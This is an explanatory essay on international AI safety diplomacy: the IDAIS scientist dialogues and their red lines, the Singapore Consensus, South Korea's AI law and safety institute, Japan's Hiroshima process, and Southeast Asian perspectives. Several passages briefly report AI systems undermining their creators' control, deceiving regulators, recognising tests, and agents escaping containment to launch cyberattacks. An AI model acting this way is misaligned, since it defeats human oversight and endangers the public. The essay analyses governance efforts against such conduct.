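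AIR Net's membership is also lopsided, with 22 of its 30 expert members working at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. The others have ties to countries including Germany, Brazil, Russia, Turkey, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and none works at an American university. The network gives Chinese researchers a way to meet colleagues from countries that the 2020 paper largely left out, but it does little about the mistrust between Americans and Chinese that the paper began with.

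### How the International Dialogues work

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have the narrower purpose of getting senior scientists from China and the West to agree on how to prevent catastrophe. Two of the four founders, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The other two are Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* was among the books translated into Chinese, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu. They first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), issued by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, just before Britain's AI summit, lists 19 signatories, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions.

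The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the meetings and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from companies that develop AI. Its head, Fynn Heide, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* with two others. The paper came out on the same day as the first statement and explains much of the thinking behind the format. Guest and colleagues want participants to solve a problem together rather than negotiate. They advise organisers to keep confidential who said what, leave time for socialising, and split people into smaller groups when discussion stalls. Participants from third countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. Guest and colleagues also warn against dwelling on military uses of AI, which encourage people to think in terms of winning, and against sharing technical details that could help someone build a more powerful system.

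The participants write and sign a consensus statement during each meeting. In Beijing in 2024, they finished it on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) explains that drafting took up the first half of the Venice event later that year, and that policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the rest.

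Gardels's magazine article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* printed long passages of the Venice statement that differ in places from the official text and presumably come from an earlier draft. In Gardels's version, new research funds should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development, where the official text has "a significant fraction". The two previous statements had both called for a third, so someone in Venice probably thought the figure was too high or too precise.

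| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Risks from frontier AI in general | Compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, a way to shut down systems that cross red lines, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Five limits on what AI systems may do, access to world markets only for countries that enforce them, a third of research budgets for safety |
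| Venice, September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines | Joint emergency plans, proof of safety before release, funds for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing before release, delayed or restricted access to dangerous models, compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

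### From red lines to cyberattacks

The first statement, from IDAIS (2023), called for red lines but did not define them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, set out five. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, act to increase its own power unduly, give substantial help to people designing weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Nor should any system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. Developers would bear the burden of proving that their systems stayed within these limits.

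In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement and proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Limited testing would be enough below a threshold, but above it the developer would have to submit a *safety case*, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts might have to approve it before the developer continued training or released the model. The scientists also asked governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI's capabilities.

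The Venice statement says a lot about remedies but is vague about the risks, as Futurism complained, though it refers readers to the Beijing red lines, which are fairly specific. More seriously, the safety case that the statement describes may be impossible to write. The signatories asked developers for quantitative proof that would depend on the science needed to control advanced AI, which they admitted did not yet exist.

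The signatories of the statement from the 2025 Shanghai meeting wrote that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Tse, Concordia's head, took part in the meeting and signed the statement, so this is an insider's reading, but the wording clearly differs.

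At the London meeting, held over three days at the Royal Society, the scientists turned to how terrorists, criminals and lone individuals might use AI to attack hospitals and power grids or to design pathogens. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), on preventing AI-driven attacks from doing widespread harm to society, contains the full text of their statement. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds, written into a legal agreement, that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, one of the few safeguards available for a model that anyone can modify. They mentioned loss of control only near the end,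 among future risks.

Cyberattacks and weapons were already among the Beijing red lines, but the London scientists gave them priority because AI had improved so much. Some systems could now do in hours the coding work that had taken expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The choice may also have been tactical. Governments disagree about whether AI might escape human control, but few would object to measures against terrorists. A government can also support such measures without admitting that its own companies are dangerous.

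The London statement is more practical than its predecessors, with steps that a cybersecurity agency could begin at once, but it is less ambitious. It sets no target for spending on safety and does not repeat the demand to shut down systems that cross a line. By September 2026 the Beijing limit on cyberattacks already looked out of date. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told diplomats that AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. Whether these attacks crossed the Beijing limit depends on how much damage they did.

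### The comparison with Pugwash

The Beijing statement credits coordination between scientists and governments with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto against nuclear weapons in 1955, and two years later scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels says the conferences that followed influenced the ban on most nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. He edits *Noema*, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so this is a sympathetic account. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

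It is hard to know how much Pugwash contributed to the treaties. American and Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign the test ban in 1963, including their fear after the Cuban missile crisis the year before. Pugwash scientists may have given them workable proposals and some confidence in the other side's intentions without causing the agreement.

Guest and colleagues, drawing on historians of the conferences, are less enthusiastic about Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism, paid for much of the work, which damaged Pugwash's reputation in the United States. President Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of looking friendly to communist stooges. Other critics thought the conferences were too *anti*-communist. Participants often failed to set aside their national loyalties, but their belief that scientists could do so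 helped to preserve goodwill when relations between their governments were bad.

Some of these problems have close parallels in the AI dialogues. Soviet participants generally had stronger ties to their government than Americans did, and the same is probably true of Chinese participants now. Three signatories of the early IDAIS statements have led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the central and city governments fund. Such ties make it harder for a Western scientist to know whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal opinion, but they may also give a Chinese participant who is persuaded a better chance of reaching officials. The Safe AI Forum refuses money from AI companies, which suggests that its organisers learned from the trouble over Eaton.

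The comparison is weaker on what a treaty would control. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and could decide to limit them, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. American satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, but there is no equally simple way to check what a company is doing inside a data centre. The Venice scientists understood this, so they asked for funding to develop verification methods. Pugwash also had more time, since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came fifteen years after its first conference, while the London statement warned of serious attacks within a year.

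### A small group that cannot bind anyone

Critics can reasonably object that the dialogues bring together a few eminent people who already agree. The lists of signatories published by IDAIS partly support this. Forty-seven people signed at least one of the first three statements, and 11 of them, including three organisers, signed all three. But 14 of the 33 signatories in Venice were new, among them Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and an official of Singapore's media and communications regulator. The three lists include nobody based in Japan, South Korea or India.

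The criticism that the participants are like-minded is harder to answer. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to invite people who are keen to improve AI safety and will take part constructively. That is sensible if the aim is to produce proposals, but the resulting consensus is weak evidence of what scientists in either country think in general. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has often dismissed fears of human extinction, is not among the 47. The statements do show that concern about catastrophic risk is not confined to the West, because several of China's most senior computer scientists have signed them.

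People at Track II meetings can speak freely partly because they cannot bind anyone to what they agree. Guest and colleagues recommend telling participants how little influence some of the other participants have, so that nobody feels betrayed when a university or company ignores what its scientist has signed. Influence has to come later, through the officials who hear the proposals and the positions that participants hold elsewhere. Bengio, for example, has led the main international scientific report on AI safety and has addressed the Security Council. Zhang, who is a founder of the dialogues and so not a neutral witness, has said that governments, including China's, drew on the statements when writing policy.

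A bigger weakness is that few people from American companies signed, because many of the requests are addressed to developers. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. Only one current employee of a leading American developer, a researcher at Anthropic, appears on the first three lists of signatories. In Shanghai, the signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun and Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI. Dialogue among professors cannot show that OpenAI or Google would accept a delay if their Chinese competitors promised to do the same.

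Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Washington and Beijing also opened an official dialogue around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. The argument that scientists can talk when governments cannot is therefore weaker than it was in 2023. But diplomats still need technical proposals, and scientists can test an idea such as a shared threshold for dangerous models before either government has to take a position on it. If the official talks break down, as talks between rivals often do, scientists will still know whom to contact in the other country.

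## The case for Japan, South Korea and Singapore as intermediaries

When Chinese and American scientists meet, a host from neither country may find it easier to attract companies and officials from both. Some people think Japan, South Korea and Singapore are well placed to host such meetings. They also hope these countries will turn general worries about AI into tests and standards that engineers can use, and will speak for parts of Asia that have had little say in the debate.

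Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan Singapore's meetings, has argued that Singapore gets on well with both China and the West. Singapore does not expect to build the most advanced AI, so it has a strong interest in keeping the countries that might build it talking to each other.

Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI safety institute, has a more technical role in mind for the country, as a third-party evaluator. If Washington and Beijing ever agree to limit AI, each will want to check that the other is complying, but neither is likely to let the other inspect its most important systems. The article *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) reports that Kim would put South Korea forward for the job and can imagine a control regime for AI that resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Kim called the evaluator's role a hope for now, because South Korea would first need frontier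 technology and better testing skills.

Park Ji-hwan, whose company trains specialists in AI reliability, gave the same reporter a reason to start with everyday uses. He thinks AI standards will need trial and error, just as doctors learned from long clinical experience when to treat high blood pressure. A country that tries out international standards in its factories and public services, and reports what fails, would earn a say in the next version.

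Ministers have given diplomatic reasons. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) quotes South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, as saying that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. Nordot (2024) reported that in the same month Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, promised to lead on global rules for generative AI through a framework of like-minded nations. Kishida's plan is quite different from Tegmark's, since like-minded countries can agree on standards without China.

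### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 Singapore gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. A planning committee of eight had drafted a text, drawing on the International AI Safety Report led by Bengio and on research agendas from companies, universities and government institutes. It sent the draft to all attendees and revised it over several rounds of comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the published result.

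The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides technical research into three areas. Risk assessment means working out how likely and how severe a harm is. It needs better benchmarks, more precise measurement, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without anyone stealing it. Research on building trustworthy systems covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control begins after deployment, when people monitor a system, intervene if it misbehaves, and help society adapt to its effects. The boundaries between areas are loose, so a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could fall under either of the last two, depending on whether it is counted as part of the system.

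The organisers made agreement easier by leaving out research on policy. They also emphasised "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that competitors can share without losing much. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety, because a crash is bad for both. Song and colleagues think AI developers could share some methods of risk evaluation and verification for the same reason.

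Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a small part of the control area in the first edition. More people were misusing AI and more systems were malfunctioning, so preventing harm was not enough. The new edition also puts more emphasis on models that recognise when someone is testing them, and on open-weight models, which it places 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

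A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Under "least privilege", for instance, an agent gets access only to the data and tools it needs. Other principles are that people should be able to interrupt an agent and trace its actions afterwards. The report draws on developers' practices and compares them with rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It is the closest the Singapore meetings have come to writing a standard. Usable tools already exist for some of the principles, but those for groups of interacting agents still depend on unfinished research.

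The lists of contributors are good evidence that Singapore can convene both sides. In 2025, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part alongside Chinese scientists from universities and state-backed laboratories, but the list includes nobody from a major Chinese AI company. In 2026, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei were also represented, but DeepSeek was not. The IDAIS statements, by contrast, have few signatories from American companies.

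Singapore has also brought in Japan and South Korea, but in both years every contributor listed with a Japanese or Korean affiliation works at one of the two countries' government safety institutes. The leadership includes fewer newcomers than the list of participants. All four founders of IDAIS sat on the 2026 steering committee, as did Brian Tse of Concordia AI, which also supplied one of the three lead writers.

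Neither list names anyone from an American federal agency, while the 2026 list includes two researchers from an academy under China's industry ministry. So Singapore has brought together the scientists and the companies, but not both governments.

It is also unclear how much effect the consensus has had. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not help much unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. A list of research priorities cannot provide those incentives. It might attract money to neglected subjects, but nobody seems to have traced any funding to either edition.

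Singapore's AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does more practical work. Its page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation with the Korean institute of whether AI agents can complete routine work without leaking data. The institute also reports on a challenge in which participants from 14 countries tried to extract private data from AI applications in English and regional languages.

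### South Korea: a summit, a law and six testers

South Korea and Britain hosted the second global AI summit, known as the Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) describes the meetings as mostly virtual. The summit's best-known result was a set of promises from 16 companies, twice as many as made commitments at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* describes the Bletchley group as "Western-centric". The Seoul group included Zhipu from China, the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea.

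The companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and manage severe risks. The UK government announced that the companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them, and each company decides which risks are intolerable.

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Naver, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several others. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, did not publish one by the February 2025 deadline. China's government had signed the Bletchley declaration but not the ministers' statement in Seoul. The summit was therefore only a partial success as a test of whether South Korea can bring in Beijing.

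South Korea has gone further than Japan or Singapore in making safety a legal duty. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers the labelling of AI-generated material, "high-impact" uses such as health care, and the safety of "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that developers of high-performance systems may have to draw up a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. The law also applies to foreign systems if they affect people or markets in South Korea.

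*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports officials' claim that no other country had put safety duties for frontier AI into law. The claim is true only because it counts countries and so leaves out the European Union, whose duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, at a tenth of the Korean threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Training runs above the Korean threshold are so expensive that the Korean duties probably fall mainly on American and Chinese companies for now.

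Nobody yet knows how strictly the government will enforce them. The International Trade Administration, an American agency that advises exporters, says the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) reported that start-ups complained at the outset about vague wording. Ten months later Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, told a meeting in Seoul that it was still unclear which companies had which duties. 김's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026), on the confusion over the law's scope, also reports criticism that victims have no adequate procedure for compensation when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident.

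Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law deals with high-impact uses in general terms and has no adequate system for dangerous models. Others would loosen the rules, for instance by exempting simple image editing from the labelling requirement.

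The South Korean institute that would have to test such models opened in November 2024 and is small. 김's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (2026) reports figures that legislator Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the government and compared with other countries' figures.

| Country | Staff in September 2026 | Planned staff | Annual budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | not reported | 8.9 |
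| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, 200 in the long term | more than 80 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23 |
| Britain | about 200, over 100 of them technical | not reported | about 122 |

The staff numbers are not fully comparable, because the Korean figure counts only the people at the institute who test models. The budgets are a better guide, and Britain's is nearly 14 times South Korea's. The Korean evaluators check whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether users can get around the safeguards. They have five servers, two of them rented, with the specialised chips that large models need. Lee's office doubts that this is enough to test the largest models properly.

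Lee wants the law to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring, since it currently belongs to a larger state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The institute has also lacked openness. It had kept its evaluations private since its launch and decided to start publishing them only in June 2026, according to 이's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). An evaluator will need a public record of sound findings if it wants Washington and Beijing to trust its work.

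### Japan and the Hiroshima process

Japan's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began when Japan hosted the G7 in Hiroshima in May 2023. By December the group's digital ministers had adopted the process's principles and voluntary code of conduct. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including identifying risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system with 39 questions based on the code. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the reports.

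*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States, and found the answers hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described their policies as a whole, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. The paper still found that reporting had some value inside companies, because it made departments coordinate and gave less experienced firms a reason to improve their procedures. It also recommended stronger verification of what companies report.

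Growth then stalled. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American policy group, counted only 25 reporting organisations in May 2026. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting framework, with separate questions for companies that build models, build applications, or use other companies' systems. More than 50 organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, promised to report (OECD, 2026). But the new version is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and many of those that promised are little-known French companies. The number of reports may therefore rise much faster than public knowledge of frontier models.

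The reporting system cannot connect American and Chinese developers. Organisations may report only if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek cannot file reports.

Japan has had more success in reaching the rest of Asia. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of governments that support the Hiroshima process, and by March 2026 the group had 66 member countries and regions. The action plan the group adopted in Tokyo consists of voluntary projects, many of them seminars and training courses (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). In one of the more substantial projects, Japan and Singapore will compare the Hiroshima code with the AI governance guide published by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). A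 company that follows one could then see what more it must do to satisfy the other.

Japan has also backed the OECD's work with Southeast Asian governments. The OECD's *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia* describes a meeting in Tokyo in May 2025, where more than 80 experts and policymakers discussed topics including crop breeding and disaster warnings. It also describes a workshop in Bangkok that August, where 20 senior policymakers and experts helped design a toolkit for writing AI policy. They worried about the shortage of good data in local languages, dependence on foreign computing power, and the effects of AI on jobs.

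Those concerns are quite different from loss of control. If Japan is to speak for the region, it will have to raise them in G7 meetings too, but the published accounts mostly describe ideas passing the other way, from the OECD to Southeast Asia. Singapore has a stronger claim to represent its neighbours because it belongs to ASEAN and chairs the ASEAN working group on AI governance.

The Japanese government opened its safety institute in February 2024, nine months before South Korea's. The institute now has a much larger budget and plans to grow to about six times its present size. The two institutes have begun to work together directly. 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026) reports that 30 researchers and engineers attended their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle more than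 one kind of input, such as text and images. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

Japanese researchers have built their own international connections. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) links scientists in Japan with alignment researchers abroad. The Technical AI Safety Conference brought Japanese and foreign researchers together in Tokyo in April 2024 and again in 2025. These groups are small, but they let Japanese scientists enter the field without going through a ministry, and their meetings can cover technical questions that the Hiroshima questionnaire does not.

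### Allies and competitors

Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States and host large numbers of American troops. Singapore has close military ties with Washington but no mutual defence treaty. Chinese participation fits these differences. Chinese companies and state researchers have joined Singapore's meetings, while China's government did not join the Seoul ministers' statement and Japan built its process around the G7, which does not include China. But these alliances may not be the main reason. Singapore asked people to agree on research topics, which is much easier than asking governments to sign a declaration.

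Kim's proposal for a third-party evaluator would test South Korea's independence more severely. American officials can already examine many Chinese models, because Chinese companies often release the weights. In July 2026 the American government's testing centre evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), without needing a third country's help. The strongest American models are closed, so Beijing has more to gain than Washington from an outside inspector. But South Korea would have to persuade American companies to let it examine their systems, and then persuade China that an American ally had reported everything it found. An evaluation run jointly by several countries' institutes might be easier to trust, and Kim has told the British officials who coordinate the institutes' network that South Korea would take part in one.

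Commercial interest is at least as serious a problem. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government will start a frontier AI programme in March 2027 and plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in it. That is more than 500 times the safety institute's annual budget, though the investment presumably covers several years. An institute that depends on a government with its own frontier model will find it harder to convince foreigners that it judges their models fairly.

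South Korea has a reasonable motive for building its own AI model. According to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026), fears over access to foreign AI have sped up the country's plans for a model to defend critical infrastructure. A country that relies on American companies for its cyberdefences may hesitate to publish evaluation results that embarrass them. With its own model, South Korea would have less to fear from those companies, but it would also be competing with them. If Kim is right that an evaluator needs frontier technology, it would be hard for South Korea to do the job without either relying on these companies or competing with them.

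Japan and Singapore have commercial interests too. SoftBank, one of the companies that promised to file a Hiroshima report, is among OpenAI's biggest investors. The Singapore agency that helps run the scientific meetings is responsible for both promoting and regulating the country's digital industries. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus present safety research as a way to give companies "maximal space for innovation". This framing probably helps attract developers, but it also makes the meetings an unlikely place to discuss whether anyone should stop building more powerful systems.

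Even a fully independent intermediary could be left out of the important decisions. 김's *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (2026) argues that the safety debate is narrowing to the countries and companies that own frontier models, as the companies that discover new risks also write the tests and standards for them. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards specialist at the research institute that houses South Korea's safety institute, doubts that companies can set standards alone, because a document that OpenAI or Anthropic calls a standard gains authority only through a public process that others accept.

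## The case that the AI safety agenda reflects too few countries' concerns

A host such as Singapore can bring more countries into a discussion without changing its agenda, but two groups think the agenda has to change as well. Scholars and nonprofits argue that AI safety neglects harms that people in poorer countries already suffer. Several governments, of which China's and India's are the most active, care more about economic development, access to AI and an equal voice in making the rules. The two groups use similar language, but the scholars mostly want more power for communities, while the governments want it for states.

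### The Global Majority critique

In February 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began a series of essays on how the *Global Majority* sees AI safety. Critics of Western dominance in AI policy use this term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) opened by arguing that discussions of safety had concentrated on "speculative existential risks" and played down present harms. Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America increasingly buy AI systems that Western companies designed, and depend on large technology companies for the computers to run them. If a system fails, their citizens suffer the harm but had no part in deciding what its developers should test for.

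Okolo's clearest example is the exams developers use to measure models' abilities. Companies such as OpenAI have publicised their models' scores on the American bar exam, but a hospital in Bangkok can learn very little from those scores. Okolo suggests adding tests such as Thailand's medical licensing exam and the West African school-leaving certificate. Inviting a Thai official to a summit would not solve this, because developers would still be using the wrong test. So Okolo also wants fieldwork on how people use AI in different societies, and support for local researchers who can build their own datasets and models.

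The complaint about existential risk applies more to the early AI summits than to research as a whole. Gender bias was already a prominent subject in ETO's broad count of safety articles, but the smaller, self-described AI safety community has concentrated on catastrophe.

"Global Majority" is also a loose category. Okolo includes Southeast Asia in it but calls India the first Global Majority country to have a safety institute. India launched its institute in January 2025. Two months earlier, Singapore's was already testing models with American and British partners. Singapore, a rich city-state with its own AI researchers, also has very different concerns from Laos or Myanmar.

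*AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) is closer to the existing agenda. It starts with organised crime. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked, work in the region's scam centres, and the gangs took an estimated $3.5 billion from Americans alone in 2023. AI lets one scammer hold several conversations at once and imitate a voice or a face. In a trial the essay cites, AI agents completed a scam from start to finish 36% of the time. Ee and Kraprayoon considered this mediocre, but agents have improved a great deal since early 2025.

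Safety researchers often try to measure "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives an attacker. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that uplift depends on who the attacker is and how well the victims can defend themselves. A tester in London may not know what limits a gang in Myanmar, or how little a neighbouring government spends on cybersecurity. Local experts would make the estimate more accurate, and the result would be useful in London too. Ee and Kraprayoon also worry about terrorist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines, and about Chinese cyber-espionage. The espionage makes it hard to treat the Global Majority as a single bloc with China among its leaders.

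### Southeast Asia's order of priorities

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint report by Brookings and the nonprofit AI Safety Asia, presents the most detailed alternative agenda. It draws on six roundtables held between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 1,000 participants and at least one expert on each of the region's 11 countries.

Southeast Asian countries have different concerns about AI. The Philippines has a large outsourcing industry, so it pays more attention to job losses. Vietnam, in a difficult geopolitical position, stresses data protection and cybersecurity. Myanmar is in a civil war and Timor-Leste is still building basic services, so both have little capacity to govern AI. Their discussions of it tend to be about misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime. Many countries also lack good data in their own languages,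 which is partly why Cambodian organisations are working with Singapore on a Khmer language model.

Chua and colleagues sort the region's tasks by urgency and importance. They put five in the top category:

- bringing every country up to a minimum standard of AI governance
- preparing for frontier AI
- training specialists
- making national rules compatible
- getting more Southeast Asians into international bodies

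They rate safety research as urgent but only moderately important, because few of these countries can afford much of it. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines could do the research and let their neighbours use the results.

Chua and colleagues give catastrophic risk the opposite rating, with high importance but only moderate urgency. They accept that such risks may be very urgent for the world. But governments still writing privacy laws have more immediate work, and even the richest countries have not settled how to manage catastrophic risks. Chua and colleagues would hand the subject to ASEAN, the regional bloc, so that ten or eleven small teams need not each follow it alone.

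The proposed special taskforce, called SAFER, would watch developments in AI agents and AGI, run exercises based on possible emergencies, and help governments agree on a common position. A pool of technical experts would represent the region in the bodies that write international technical standards. To keep costs down, the taskforce would have a narrow mandate, would expire unless members renewed it, and could draw on existing Japanese and European funds for ASEAN.

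This is a reasonable division of labour, but it has two weaknesses. National officials would still have to understand a regional taskforce's warnings and act on them. And "frontier AI", which is in the top category, is hard to separate in practice from catastrophic risk, which is not. Chua and colleagues count AGI as frontier AI and suggest that the minimum standard for every country might include red lines on its development, so a government that took this suggestion seriously would already be working on loss of control.

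ASEAN has taken a gentler approach, publishing voluntary guides and leaving each member to adapt them. Brunei, for instance, drafted its national guide within three months by borrowing from ASEAN's. Chua and colleagues want to keep this flexibility while making members' rules compatible, and they rule out a single regional law as unrealistic. Because ASEAN normally decides by consensus, they also propose letting willing members go ahead on safety when others are not ready. They would have ASEAN sign cooperation agreements with three groups that have had little contact with one another: the mostly Western network of safety institutes, India's institute, and China's equivalent association. But ASEAN's roadmap for responsible AI through 2030 leaves out catastrophic risk, so the taskforce would be starting almost from nothing.

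Southeast Asian governments also borrow willingly from the West. Thailand and Vietnam based draft laws on the European Union's method of sorting AI uses by risk, and Brunei has considered British cybersecurity principles. Panellists from Brunei described this as adapting good ideas to local conditions without losing sovereignty. These officials do not seem to mind much that a rule is foreign if they can choose which parts to use.

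AI Safety Asia asked participants how governments should divide their resources between existential and societal risks, and close to 70% favoured societal risks. This is weak evidence of what people in the region think, because the participants had chosen to attend and the theme of the discussions, "AI Safety: X Risks or Spectrum of Risks?", presented the two as alternatives.

### Training civil servants

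AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, does policy research, holds meetings and trains civil servants. Training makes sense in the region because in many ministries a few officials decide which systems to buy and which foreign rules to copy. An official who knows what to ask a supplier could prevent some harm even in a country with no AI law. The group also helps run an online observatory of Southeast Asian AI policies, where ministries can see what their neighbours have done.

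There is little evidence yet that the training works. The 1,000 roundtable participants show that people are interested, but nobody seems to have published an evaluation that tracks what officials do once they return to their jobs. A useful evaluation would check whether they changed a contract, blocked an unsafe purchase or wrote better rules than colleagues who had not taken the course. Chua and colleagues recommend that governments send more civil servants on such courses, but two of the three authors work for AI Safety Asia, which has a stake in whether the training is judged effective.

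The organisation has some ties to the field that the Brookings series criticises. Its advisers include Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Esben Kran, a co-founder of the European Network for AI Safety. These connections may help Southeast Asian officials reach people who test frontier models, but they also mean that the organisation's interest in catastrophic risk is not independent evidence of concern within the region.

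### Principles that change meaning

Countries that accept the same principles may still understand them differently. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from 10 countries about five common values in AI ethics: bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy. Many of the experts gave these values a different meaning from the one in international guidelines, though they did not reject them.

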